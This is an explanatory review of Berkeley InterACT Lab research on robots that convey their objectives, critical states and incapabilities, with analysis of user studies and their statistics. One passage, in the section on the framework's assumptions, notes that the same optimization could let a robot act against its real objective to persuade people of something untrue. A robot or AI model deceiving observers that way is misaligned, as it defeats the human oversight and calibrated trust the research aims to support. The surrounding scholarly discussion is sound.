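# The InterACT Lab's research on robots that communicate their objectives and incapabilities

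## What it means for a robot to be transparent

In human-robot interaction, a robot is transparent to someone to the degree that the person's mental model of it (their beliefs about its objective, policy and capabilities) is accurate. Between 2017 and 2019, Sandy Huang, Anca Dragan and several collaborators, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, developed ways for a robot to choose behavior that makes this model more accurate.

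*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a passenger in a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly before a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another car, because its objective puts safety far above efficiency. A passenger who knew those priorities would have expected the braking, but one who didn't may well be frightened, even though nothing went wrong with the driving. Huang's doctoral dissertation, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), points out that the stakes are higher with a safety driver, who may take control when the car does something odd but safe, or fail to intervene when it is about to mishandle a dangerous situation.

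People learn a robot's habits by watching it, which Huang calls passive familiarization, but what they learn depends on the situations the robot happens to meet. On an empty highway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep their lane at the speed limit, so a passenger can ride there for hours and learn almost nothing about how the car merges.

Even when people deliberately study a robot's motion, they learn to recognize it only partly. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa showed 25 people recordings of a two-armed robot reaching for a bottle in 13 different places, and told them to learn how it moves. Before and after, the participants tried to pick out the robot's real motion from three candidates. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, compared with 33% for guessing. The gain was real but modest given the favorable conditions: one narrow task, finely spaced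 examples, and people actively trying to learn. In a further experiment, people grew more comfortable standing near the robot, and many then moved closer than was safe.

### Three aims

Huang did this work as a doctoral student of Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. Dragan ran Berkeley's InterACT Lab (Interactive Autonomy and Collaborative Technologies). *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a 2016 workshop paper by Huang, Held and colleagues, was an early version of the 2017 paper, which appeared that July at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS).

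The RSS paper aims to help people anticipate what a robot will do in situations where they have never seen it act. It proposes conveying the robot's objective, since someone who understands the trade-offs can work out how the robot will act. David Held and his three co-authors also published an extended journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2019).

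*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, IROS 2018) is about knowing when to rely on a robot. Its method shows people how the robot acts in the few states where the choice of action matters greatly.

The remaining aim is to help people understand why a robot failed. At the 2018 Human-Robot Interaction conference (HRI), Kwon, Huang and Dragan presented *Expressing Robot Incapability*, in which a robot that cannot complete its task makes a movement similar to the one it would have made if it had succeeded.

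In the near term, transparency has practical benefits. People who can anticipate a robot are more comfortable around it and coordinate with it more easily. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) provides some direct evidence on coordination. It found that motion planned to express the robot's intent made physical collaboration more fluent, while purely functional motion could harm it. Safety depends on calibrated trust, because people who trust a robot too little will interfere for no reason and those who trust it too much will leave it alone in situations it can't handle. After a failure, a person who knows what the robot was attempting can help more effectively, and one who knows the cause can judge what else the robot will be unable to do.

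The 2017 paper also connects transparent objectives with a longer-term goal, building AI systems that are "trustworthy and beneficial to people". Huang's dissertation argues that as AI systems get better at optimizing their objectives, it matters more that these are the objectives designers and users actually want, and that well-chosen examples of behavior could help people check. This is still a hope, because the driving study measured only whether people could predict how a simulated car would behave, a much narrower task than auditing the objective of a powerful AI system.

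### Basic terms

The methods use terms from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to act to collect reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a car and those near it. An action is something the robot can do next, such as braking. A reward is a number assigned to each step, and the function that assigns it is the robot's objective. A policy gives the robot's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, form a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical model of acting over time.

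The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward expected from taking that action and acting well afterward. With no traffic, speeding up a little and slowing down a little have nearly equal Q-values. When the car ahead brakes hard, slowing down has a far higher Q-value than the alternatives.

In the 2017 paper the objective is a weighted sum of features:

R = θ\* · φ

Here φ lists the features of a step, such as distance to other cars or progress along the road, and θ\* lists the weights the robot actually puts on them. "Aggressive" and "defensive" are names for different weights. θ without the asterisk stands for any weights a person might believe the robot uses. Huang and colleagues want a passenger to understand the trade-offs qualitatively, well enough to predict the robot's behavior, without having to write down the equation.

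Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an objective from observed behavior. Usually a machine uses it to infer a human's objective, but in the 2017 paper the passenger uses it to infer the car's. This makes the car a teacher, so the paper draws on algorithmic teaching, which chooses examples using a model of how the learner learns.

### Legible motion and value learning

Legible motion, the subject of Dragan's doctoral work, is one of two neighboring lines of research that are easy to confuse with this one. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines it as motion that lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". Suppose a robot could be reaching for either a green object or a red one. If an observer already knew the goal was the green object, she would expect the robot to reach straight for it, and the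 paper calls such motion predictable. If she doesn't know the goal, the early part of that straight path leaves her unsure which object the robot is reaching for. A path that bends away from the red object lets her tell sooner.

Legibility covers only a robot's goal, though. Two self-driving cars can make it obvious that they have the same destination and still merge very differently. Huang's dissertation presents its framework as a generalization of legibility that also covers objectives, policies and physical limits.

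The other related research area is value learning, in which the robot infers what the human wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which only the human knows the reward function and the robot's payoff is the human's reward. In Huang's setting, the robot already has an objective, good or bad, and the human doesn't know it. A 2018 speaker biography of Dragan published by CIPPRS, a Canadian society for image processing and pattern recognition, lists transparency and value alignment as separate lines of her research.

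Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that performing a task as efficiently as possible is not, in general, the best way to teach a learner the reward function. The teacher may do better by giving up some reward to convey more information. Huang also looks for informative demonstrations, but when the robot is showing an objective or a policy, she keeps its behavior optimal and chooses which situations to put it in. The robot exaggerates its motion only when its surroundings are fixed, as when it gets stuck partway through a task.

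### Transparency as an optimization problem

The dissertation's framework came after the three papers and generalizes what they have in common. A robot's actions change an onlooker's beliefs as well as the physical world, so Huang defines an MDP in which the onlooker's beliefs are part of the state.

A person's belief about the robot, b(θ), assigns a probability to each candidate description θ. Depending on the application, θ can be the weights of an objective, the parameters of a policy, or an objective together with the robot's physical limits. The robot is completely transparent when b assigns probability 1 to the true description, θ\*.

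The robot then shows some behavior ξ in a physical situation s, and the person updates by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P_H(ξ | θ, s)

Each candidate's new probability is proportional to its old probability times how likely the behavior would be if that candidate were true. The second factor has the subscript H because it models how likely the human would think the behavior is. Most of the research program's difficulty comes from that factor.

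Finally, the robot receives a reward for the improvement:

R = log b′(θ\*) − log b(θ\*)

The logarithms come from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the true distribution has all its weight on θ\*, the divergence of the person's belief from it is −log b(θ\*), and the reward is how much that divergence falls.

Now add up the rewards over n demonstrations, with b₁ as the belief at the start:

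[log b₂(θ\*) − log b₁(θ\*)] + [log b₃(θ\*) − log b₂(θ\*)] + … + [log bₙ₊₁(θ\*) − log bₙ(θ\*)]

Every intermediate belief appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving log bₙ₊₁(θ\*) − log b₁(θ\*). The robot can't influence the person's initial belief, so it maximizes total reward by choosing the set of examples that leaves her with the highest probability on the truth.

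For instance, suppose she starts with probability 1/4 on the truth, one example misleads her down to 1/8, and the next brings her up to 1/2. The rewards are −ln 2 and +ln 4, which sum to ln 2, the same as for a single step from 1/4 to 1/2. The temporary confusion doesn't reduce the total only because Huang sets the discount factor to 1, so that an improvement counts equally whenever it comes. That seems reasonable for a training session before anyone gets into the car. It would be a poor fit for a person already working beside the robot, because it ignores the speed of inference, which legibility emphasizes.

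The reward also depends only on how much probability the person gives the true objective, not on which wrong objectives they consider. The reward is the same whether the person is torn between the true objective and a slightly more cautious one or between the true objective and a reckless one. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025), a University of Washington dissertation, avoids this by defining a system as transparent if it provides enough information about its internal state for people to accomplish their objectives. Uncertainty that has no bearing on the person's task would then not count against the robot. Applying this definition requires knowing the task, and Walker lists many possible aims, including trust, safety, recovery from failure, acceptance, monitoring, teamwork and repair.

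### A grid world with four candidates

Huang illustrates the framework with a robot on a small grid. The robot can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right, and the run ends when it enters either the dark-blue or the light-blue goal square. White squares carry no reward. The true objective gives 10 for dark blue, 1 for light blue and −10 for each grey square. The person considers four candidate objectives, because the goal rewards might be 10 and 1 or the reverse, and the grey squares might carry −10 or 0. The robot always acts optimally, with a discount factor of 0.9 inside the grid, so only its starting square is left to choose.

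The best start turns out to be the white square closest to the *light*-blue goal, the one the robot cares little about. From there it turns its back on the nearby goal and travels all the way around the grey squares to reach dark blue. A start right next to dark blue is far less informative. The reason is visible in what each candidate would have the robot do:

| Candidate (dark blue, light blue, grey) | Start near light blue | Start next to dark blue |
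|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, −10 (true) | Goes around the grey squares to dark blue | Steps into dark blue |
| 10, 1, 0 | Cuts across the grey squares to dark blue | Steps into dark blue |
| 1, 10, −10 | Goes to light blue | Leaves for light blue, avoiding grey |
| 1, 10, 0 | Goes to light blue | Leaves for light blue by the shortest path |

(The last two entries on the right assume that light blue is within reach. A reward of 10 that arrives k steps later is worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ, which stays above 1 for up to 21 extra steps.)

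In an idealized count, the person begins with probability 1/4 on each candidate and rules out any that the behavior contradicts. The long detour contradicts all three false candidates, so her probability on the truth rises from 1/4 to 1 and the robot earns ln 4, about 1.39. The single step into dark blue shows which goal the robot prefers but leaves the grey penalty uncertain, so the probability reaches only 1/2 and the robot earns ln 2, about 0.69. Huang's own calculation makes a path more probable the more reward it would earn under a candidate, so false candidates become less probable without being ruled out, but the two starts rank in the same order.

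The detour is so informative because of the paths the robot passed up. It had a goal close at hand and a shortcut to the other one, and ignoring both makes sense only if dark blue is worth much more *and* grey squares are bad. The inference about grey squares also depends on discounting. If later rewards weren't worth less, a robot indifferent to grey squares could just as well take the long way around, and the detour would be no evidence about those squares.

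### What the framework takes for granted

The grid world example works neatly because a formula models the person in it. For the framework to work with real people, they must update their beliefs roughly as Bayesians. Huang supports this assumption with cognitive science research that models how humans infer other agents' beliefs and goals from their actions. That research makes the assumption plausible in outline, but it doesn't establish which likelihoods a passenger uses when she watches a car merge.

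The framework also needs a good enough model of the person, H. Huang names this as a main challenge because nobody knows the true rule by which people update their beliefs about a robot. Her papers respond with models of imperfect human inference, and the dissertation suggests also estimating the person's beliefs during teaching. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) does this. Its teaching system keeps many guesses about what the learner believes the reward function is, revises them after each demonstration and each wrong answer on a test, and picks the next demonstration to address the gaps the tests reveal. The system still needs a model of the person, but errors in that model can be discovered before the lesson ends.

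The last premise is that the examples are truthful, meaning that the robot's actual objective or policy produces the behavior it shows. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this. If a false θ replaced θ\* in the reward and the robot could act against its real objective during the demonstration, the same optimization would search for the behavior that best convinces people of something untrue. Dragan worked out this possibility for legibility, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) lists deception among the generalizations of the formalism, along with gestures and assistive teleoperation.

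## Teaching people a robot's objective through chosen examples

The one factor the framework leaves open is how likely a person would find a behavior if the robot had a given objective. Huang and colleagues devoted most of their 2017 paper to that factor, using a simulated self-driving car. They imagine a training phase in which people watch the car handle revealing situations before they ride in it.

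The robot car always drives optimally for its true weights θ\*, so the algorithm chooses only the environment, such as where the other car is and whether the robot car has to merge. The algorithm models an observer who at first considers every candidate θ equally likely. She already knows which features matter and only has to learn their weights.

### Exact and approximate observers

The simplest observer does exact inference. She knows the best path for every candidate, and she drops a candidate for good as soon as the car does anything else:

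P(ξ | θ) = 1 if no other path would earn more reward under θ, and 0 otherwise

That model is sensible for a machine learner with access to the exact data, but a passenger only sees a car moving on a road and can't tell a perfect lane change from a very slightly worse one. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the distance d between the path she saw and the path each candidate would have produced. A *deterministic* observer eliminates every candidate whose distance exceeds a threshold τ. A *probabilistic* observer keeps all the candidates but multiplies each one's probability by e^(−λd), where a larger λ penalizes distance more heavily.

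Suppose the car merges just in front of another car, and the observer initially considers three candidate objectives equally likely. The true objective would produce exactly this path. A slightly more cautious one would also merge in front but leave a bit more room, and a very cautious one would brake and merge behind.

| Candidate | Distance from the observed path | Exact inference | Deterministic, τ = 1 | Probabilistic, λ = 1 |
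|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| Slightly more cautious | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.37 |
| Very cautious | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

(The last column comes from dividing 1, e^(−0.5) and e^(−3) by their sum, about 1.66.)

An algorithm that assumes exact inference would stop here, because its simulated student has nothing left to learn. With either of the other two models, the algorithm would show another example, preferably one in which the slightly more cautious car would do something visibly different.

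The distance can be defined in three ways. *Euclidean* distance is the average gap between the two cars' positions over time, so it models people who confuse paths that look alike. *Reward* distance is how much less reward the observed path earns under a candidate than that candidate's best path. If a candidate rewards merging in front and merging behind almost equally, its reward distance is near zero for either path, even though the Euclidean distance between the paths is large. *Strategy* distance is zero if both paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front, and infinite otherwise. Since e^(−λd) is then either 1 or 0, the deterministic and probabilistic versions are the same for strategy distance, leaving five distinct approximate models.

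To build a lesson, the algorithm tries every environment, picks the one that most increases the probability the observer assigns to θ\*, updates its estimate of her belief and repeats. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no example would raise that probability. For deterministic observers, this greedy procedure is provably near-optimal, because each example rules out a fixed set of candidates and showing it later never rules out more new ones than showing it earlier.

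Huang and colleagues set τ and λ without data about people, reasoning that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. They tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. Among the values that raised the probability of θ\* by at least 0.1 after the first example, they kept the one that produced the longest lesson.

### The driving study

The simulated highway has three lanes and one other car. Varying that car's position and speed, along with the robot's goal, gives 21,216 environments. In two-thirds of them the robot can reach its goal without interacting with the other car at all. The rest fall into three classes, with two possible strategies in each:

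| Situation | Environments | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| The robot must merge right, and the other car is in the right lane | 3,536 | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| The other car is ahead in the same lane | 1,768 | Stay behind it, or change lanes to pass |
| The other car is behind in the same lane | 1,768 | Speed up, or change lanes to let it by |

The objective has five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. With the true weights, the car isn't overly cautious about staying away from others. Huang drew 1,000 alternative sets of weights at random as the observer's candidates.

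Before testing people, Huang and colleagues tested simulated learners. The exact-inference algorithm selected a single example, because in that environment every wrong candidate objective would have produced at least slightly different driving. A simulated exact learner also found θ\* from every other sequence, including a random one, so the choice of examples would hardly matter if passengers learned this way.

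For the main study, the team recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw examples chosen by one of the six algorithms (exact inference or one of the five approximate models). Participants then saw six new environments, one for each strategy in the table. In each environment, they chose which of four paths the car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was the confidence rating if they were right and the negative of that rating if they were wrong.

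Most approximate models did little better than exact inference, but the best one, deterministic with Euclidean distance, did significantly better (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues suggest that people judge candidates by how the driving looks rather than by how much reward it would earn, and that keeping a list of objectives that are still possible may be easier than tracking a probability distribution. The evidence for both explanations is thin, because the choice of distance measure had only a marginal effect (p = 0.07) and the choice between deterministic and probabilistic models made no detectable difference.

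Without a planned lesson, a passenger would realistically learn by watching whatever happens. A follow-up study simulated this by showing eight randomly drawn environments to 33 new people, 28 of whom passed the check. The best algorithm scored higher than random examples, but not significantly (p = 0.23), and the algorithm that assumes exact inference appeared to do worse than random ones.

To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky random lesson, Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how well they would teach an exact learner, and used the median one. But their simulation showed that an exact learner does equally well with very different lessons, so this ranking is a poor guide to which random lesson would be typical for a human.

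### Seeing one strategy and not the other

The disappointing comparison with random examples led to the finding that people did well on a test when they had seen the car use the relevant strategy. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. Someone who has watched the car merge in front several times, and never behind, tends to conclude that it always merges in front.

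Huang and colleagues turned this into a count of "helpful" examples. For a given test, the count is the number of examples that used the correct strategy. If there were none, it is minus the number that used the opposite strategy. Three examples of merging in front and none of merging behind therefore count as +3 for a merge-in-front test and −3 for a merge-behind test. This count correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83), while the total number of examples had almost no correlation with it (r = 0.03). The first figure probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because the researchers devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data.

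The finding also makes the paper's main comparison harder to interpret. The exact-inference group saw one example, which can cover only one strategy and may mislead people about the opposite one. The approximate model's advantage could therefore come partly from examples that cover more strategies, even if it describes human inference no better.

The team then added coverage to the algorithm. Once no example would appreciably raise the probability on θ\*, the algorithm adds the most informative example of each missing strategy. In a new study, 63 people (53 after the attention check) saw either this lesson or one random example of each of the eight strategies, counting two for the environments without interaction. The combined method beat the original random lesson (p = 0.049), but random examples with coverage did not (p = 0.159).

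### How far to trust the comparisons

These results are weaker than their p-values suggest. The deterministic Euclidean model was chosen as "the best model" because it scored highest in the main study, and the comparison with exact inference then reused the same scores. The highest of five noisy scores will usually be an overestimate. A standard Bonferroni correction for five comparisons would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .01, which p = 0.025 would not meet. The paper describes the advantage of the combined method as significant "modulo compensating for multiple hypotheses". At p = 0.049, that advantage would no longer be significant after correcting for even one additional comparison.

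The printed result for coverage also contains an error. The paper reports the effect of coverage, averaged over both ways of choosing examples, as F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = .07, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .18. A *t* statistic of 1.82 with 107 degrees of freedom would give .07, so the number may just be a *t* statistic mislabeled as F. The same mismatch appears in Huang's dissertation.

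Huang and colleagues also argue that the observer model must contribute something, because coverage with the model beat the random lesson and coverage without it did not. That doesn't follow, because one p-value fell just below .05 and the other above it, and they report no direct test between the two coverage groups. Those two groups were recruited later than the groups without coverage, and everyone learned about the same car with the same weights. A replication with new participants and several objectives would settle much of this.

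### Whether people infer objectives at all

All five approximate observers are based on the premise that people work out the robot's objective and then use it to predict what the robot will do in new situations. There is good evidence that people often understand each other this way. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews experiments in which adults, children and even infants take account of an agent's goals and the costs of its actions. Some psychologists conclude that common sense includes a "naïve utility calculus", in which we treat others as roughly maximizing their utility.

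That is still far from a passenger estimating five weights. Ho and Griffiths note that cognitive models usually represent other minds with structure, such as discrete objects, while engineers use weights on continuous features. People also explain behavior by habits and norms. A passenger who thinks the car has a habit of merging in front will expect it to do so every time, which is what the coverage result looks like.

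Research on teaching suggests another possibility. Ho and Griffiths note that illustrating the even numbers with 2, 4, 6 is far more helpful than with 2, 2, 2. A learner who knows the teacher is trying to help can draw stronger conclusions from the choice of examples. Huang's observer model accounts only for how the car drove in each environment, not for how the examples were chosen. If real participants assumed that the lesson was a fair selection, they would take never seeing the car merge behind as evidence that it doesn't.

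### When the observer model is wrong

In the 2019 extension, Huang tested several of these assumptions in simulation. Teaching was much less effective for simulated learners who ignored either acceleration or turning, because behavior that made sense with five features no longer looked optimal with four. In half of the teaching examples, the best path under the learner's reduced objective differed from the one the car took, so an exact learner would eliminate the correct weights. Learners who considered an *extra* feature did about as well as before, although Huang counted them as successful whatever weight they gave it.

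The learners who ignored acceleration produced results similar to those of the human study. Huang suggests that participants may have overlooked how hard the car braked because they watched a video and couldn't feel it.

A mismatch in τ or λ could be just as damaging. Simulated learners who were twice as conservative as assumed, and so slower to give up candidates, learned almost nothing from any lesson. Those who were half as conservative as assumed generally learned well from the lessons built for approximate observers using reward or Euclidean distance. The original search for τ and λ tried values a factor of ten apart, a much larger gap than the twofold error that made teaching fail in this simulation.

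Huang also considered that people might rely on remembered cases. In her exemplar model, someone facing a new merge recalls earlier merges and expects a similar path with the same strategy. A hybrid model computes a path's probability from the inferred objective and again from memory, then takes the smaller value, so the person expects a path only if both support it.

Huang compared the models' predictions with participants' average confidence ratings for each path. Inference alone gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.40, and memory alone gave 0.40. The hybrids reached 0.40 to 0.61, depending on which inference model they included. This is an improvement in fit, though even 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation. Huang also based the hybrid's form on the coverage pattern in these same studies, and she didn't test whether lessons designed for a hybrid learner teach people better.

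### Imitation and inference compared

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested the rival explanations more directly. They built some lessons for a learner who uses IRL and others for one who uses imitation learning, predicting that the agent will repeat what it did in similar states without inferring a goal. In simulations, a lesson usually worked best for the type of learner it was designed for.

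The researchers then recruited 147 people to each study one lesson and predict nine further actions. In one task, an agent in a simulator of HIV treatment chose between drug combinations based on six biomarkers, with the medical names disguised. On this task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, and only one described inferring a goal. Participants given the imitation lesson predicted 45% of actions correctly, compared with 33% for those given the IRL lesson and 25% for guessing.

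The other task was a grid world with colored tiles. Participants scored 38% after one lesson and 37% after the other, where guessing would score 20%. They were more divided in how they described their reasoning. 27% described reasoning about goals, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The goal reasoners got 66% right and the imitators 27%. Goal reasoning may not have caused the better scores, because someone who had figured out that the agent was heading for blue squares would naturally say so afterward.

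Lage and colleagues suspect that people fall back on imitation when they don't understand a domain. That would be somewhat encouraging for Huang's approach, since most passengers know a lot about driving. But it would also mean that no single observer model is likely to suit every robot, or even every person watching the same robot.

### Choosing examples that surprise the learner

Later work has kept the IRL premise and tried to follow the learner's beliefs more closely. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot for which crossing mud carries the same penalty as three ordinary actions. The robot first makes a two-action detour around mud, which shows that mud is bad but not how bad. A person might now expect it to make a four-action detour too, so the useful next example shows the robot driving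 through mud because going around would take four extra actions.

The algorithm finds such examples by sampling objectives the person could still believe the robot has, simulating how a robot would act under each one, and picking the demonstration that most reduces the remaining possibilities. It then draws a new sample from the updated belief. Lee and colleagues point out that Huang's method keeps its initial sample throughout, so a poor draw at the start can slow learning.

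They tested this on 216 people in three grid-based tasks, against an earlier method that considers only one-step deviations from the robot's path. The new lessons raised the share of correct predictions from 37% to 44% on hard tests but lowered it from 90% to 83% on easy ones, with no significant difference overall. Participants also reported more mental effort with the new lessons. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations, though highly informative to a modeled learner, departed too far from what people expected.

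The test-guided system in their follow-up, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret here is how much less reward people's predicted paths would earn than the robot's own.

Even so, people seem to reach a limit in learning more nuanced policies, according to *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025). This may be because these lessons show only correct behavior. Borrowing from mathematics teaching, Narayan had participants correct wrong demonstrations and explain their reasoning. The results suggest that this helps people remember the policy over time. As in Lage's grid world, participants who reasoned in an IRL-like way predicted the robot best. But neither study assigned participants a way of reasoning, so those who reasoned about goals may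 just have been better at the task to begin with.

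## Showing critical states so that people trust a robot the right amount

Trusting a robot means being willing to rely on it. That trust is appropriate when people rely on the robot where it acts correctly and step in where it fails. A safety driver who never touches the wheel trusts her car a lot, but her trust is appropriate only if the car can handle every situation it encounters. Raising trust is therefore not an achievement in itself. Huang and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without causing an accident still doesn't know which situations it can't handle.

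### Why learned policies need a different method

The driving lessons in the 2017 paper depended on a car that perfectly optimizes its objective. Such a car makes the same trade-offs everywhere, so a passenger who watches it merge learns something about how it will pass other cars. A neural network that has learned to drive by trial and error may not be this consistent. It might handle heavy traffic but fail in a simple situation.

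Huang explains the difficulty using her framework, in which θ stands for the network's parameters when the policy is learned. There may be a huge number of these parameters, and a large enough network could do almost anything in one state without changing what it does in the others. An observer therefore learns from each example only what the robot does in that state. To convey the whole policy, the robot would have to show what it does in every possible state.

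Her solution relies on the fact that most states don't call for any particular action. In one of her grid worlds, a robot can move only up or right, and its policy comes from rewards of 10 for one goal and 1 for another. At a single square, a wrong move puts the better goal permanently out of reach. If the robot shows what it does there, and a person learns that it has no strong preference anywhere else, that person knows most of what matters about the policy.

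### Two definitions of a critical state

Huang and colleagues give two definitions. One uses the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choice of action is. A state s is critical if

H(π(·|s)) < t

where π(·|s) is the policy's probabilities over actions in that state and t is a threshold. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action, and highest when all actions are equally likely.

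The other definition compares the best action with an average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The average is over all available actions, so the left-hand side is the robot's expected loss from acting at random for one step. If four possible actions have Q-values of 10, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 2.5 and the gap is 7.5. If the Q-values are 10, 9, 9 and 10, the average is 9.5 and the gap is only 0.5. With a threshold of 5, for example, only the first state is critical.

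The entropy definition works only if the policy is random where it can afford to be. Ordinary reinforcement learning often ends in a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, even when another would do equally well. Its entropy is then close to zero everywhere, and every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues instead use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at each step:

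reward + α · H(π(·|s))

A larger α makes randomness more valuable. For a single choice, the best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). With α = 1, the robot in the first state above takes the best action more than 99.9% of the time. In the second state it takes each of the two best actions about 37% of the time and each of the others about 13%.

The Q-value gap would distinguish these two states however the robot was trained. But training also affects what people can correctly conclude from seeing the critical states. They can conclude that the robot has "no strong preference anywhere else" only if, under its policy, the robot really does vary its actions in the remaining states.

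The researchers found the Q-value definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can collect the randomness bonus by varying its actions in ways that have no effect. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands at some maximum, all commands beyond it turn the car equally sharply. The policy can then vary its commands beyond the maximum while always steering hard.

### What the user should do

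The method assumes that the user is an expert at the task, with her own idea of which states are critical. Before deploying the robot, she watches what it does in the states that are critical by its own estimates. She may see something that makes her refuse to use it. If she goes ahead and supervises it, every state she encounters falls into one of three cases:

| State | What she should do | Reason |
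|---|---|---|
| Not critical to her | Leave the robot alone | She doesn't mind which action it takes |
| Critical to her and to the robot | Leave the robot alone | She has seen and approved what it does |
| Critical to her but not to the robot | Take control immediately | The robot has no strong preference for the right action |

Without the lesson, she couldn't tell the last two cases apart, and might be tempted to grab the wheel in both.

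The robot's critical states can also reveal errors. A false positive is a state that is critical to the robot but not to the user, such as an empty crosswalk where the car treats stopping as essential. A false negative is the reverse, as when stopping at a red light isn't critical to the car. An incorrect action is the wrong response to a state that really is critical. Huang and colleagues consider false positives the least serious, but they think any of these errors could mean the robot has failed to learn something basic.

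The argument for leaving the robot alone in the middle row is weaker than it looks, because the user has approved the robot's behavior in a handful of examples and has to judge whether the current state is similar enough to one of them.

### Errors in Pong

To find out how people respond to each kind of error, the researchers made up sets of critical states for the video game Pong. They divided 72 people into six groups. One group saw only correct critical states, and four groups each saw a set that included one error: a false negative, a false positive, a weaker false positive or an incorrect action. The sixth group learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Participants then said whether they would take control in each of six game situations.

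People who saw an incorrect action trusted the robot much less than people who saw the correct set. They were also less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). False positives and false negatives had no significant effect on these ratings. People who saw them tended to take control more often in the two critical situations, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.11). With about a dozen people per condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

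The weak response to false negatives is a problem for the method, because the last row of the table depends on people noticing them. Huang and colleagues suggest that participants gave the robot the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

People also intervened when they didn't need to. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behavior still took control in a critical situation, although they had watched the robot handle similar ones. They tended to take control less often than people who knew only the win rate, so watching the robot may have helped, but many of them still trusted it too little.

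### Two driving policies

The main study used two learned policies in a highway simulator, where the robot car could steer but not brake and had to pass slower traffic. One policy was trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 timesteps on average, while the other was trained for 3,000 and crashed once per 640. Many of these crashes were unavoidable for a car that can't brake, but the less-trained policy also failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle.

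To choose what to show, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 timesteps and kept the 10% of states with the largest Q-value gaps. Many of these were nearly identical, so an algorithm grouped them into ten clusters based on similarity in the network's internal representation. Participants saw the most critical state from each cluster. Two of the ten states shown for the worse policy were false positives, and its critical states were simpler on average.

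Each of the 60 participants learned about both policies in one of three ways: from the policies' critical states, from a one-minute recording of each policy, or from randomly chosen states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

The answers about taking control gave the clearest result. Whether people distinguished the two policies depended on how they had learned about them (p = 0.005 for the interaction). Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference between the policies.

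The trust ratings pointed in the same direction, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.1). The only significant result among the ratings was that people who had seen the critical states agreed more with the better policy about which situations were crucial (p = 0.01).

The result on taking control may also be less certain than its p-value suggests. The test has 777 degrees of freedom, although only 60 people took part, because it counts each person's seven answers about a policy separately. It allows for some people being quicker to take control in general, but someone who disliked one policy would probably show it in all seven answers about that policy, so those answers would not be independent evidence. The trust question avoids this problem because each person answered it only once per policy.

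### Was the extra trust warranted?

Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control overall, even from the worse policy. Huang and colleagues defined appropriate trust in this study as trusting the better policy more than the worse one. The method met that standard, but a supervisor also needs to know where the worse policy will fail.

The less-trained policy failed in at least two of the seven critical situations. Letting it keep control would be sensible in situations it could handle but dangerous in those two. The main analysis combines all seven, so it can't show whether people became more trusting in the right situations. Participants who had seen critical states were consistently more inclined to take control from the less-trained policy, which looks more like a general impression that it drove worse than knowledge of its particular faults.

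Fewer interventions could still be an improvement, because people often intervened needlessly in Pong. A better test would count interventions that prevented a failure separately from those that interrupted a robot that was doing fine. Ratings can't separate the two kinds, which also limits what we can learn by asking people how much they trust a robot that fails.

### What the method asks of people

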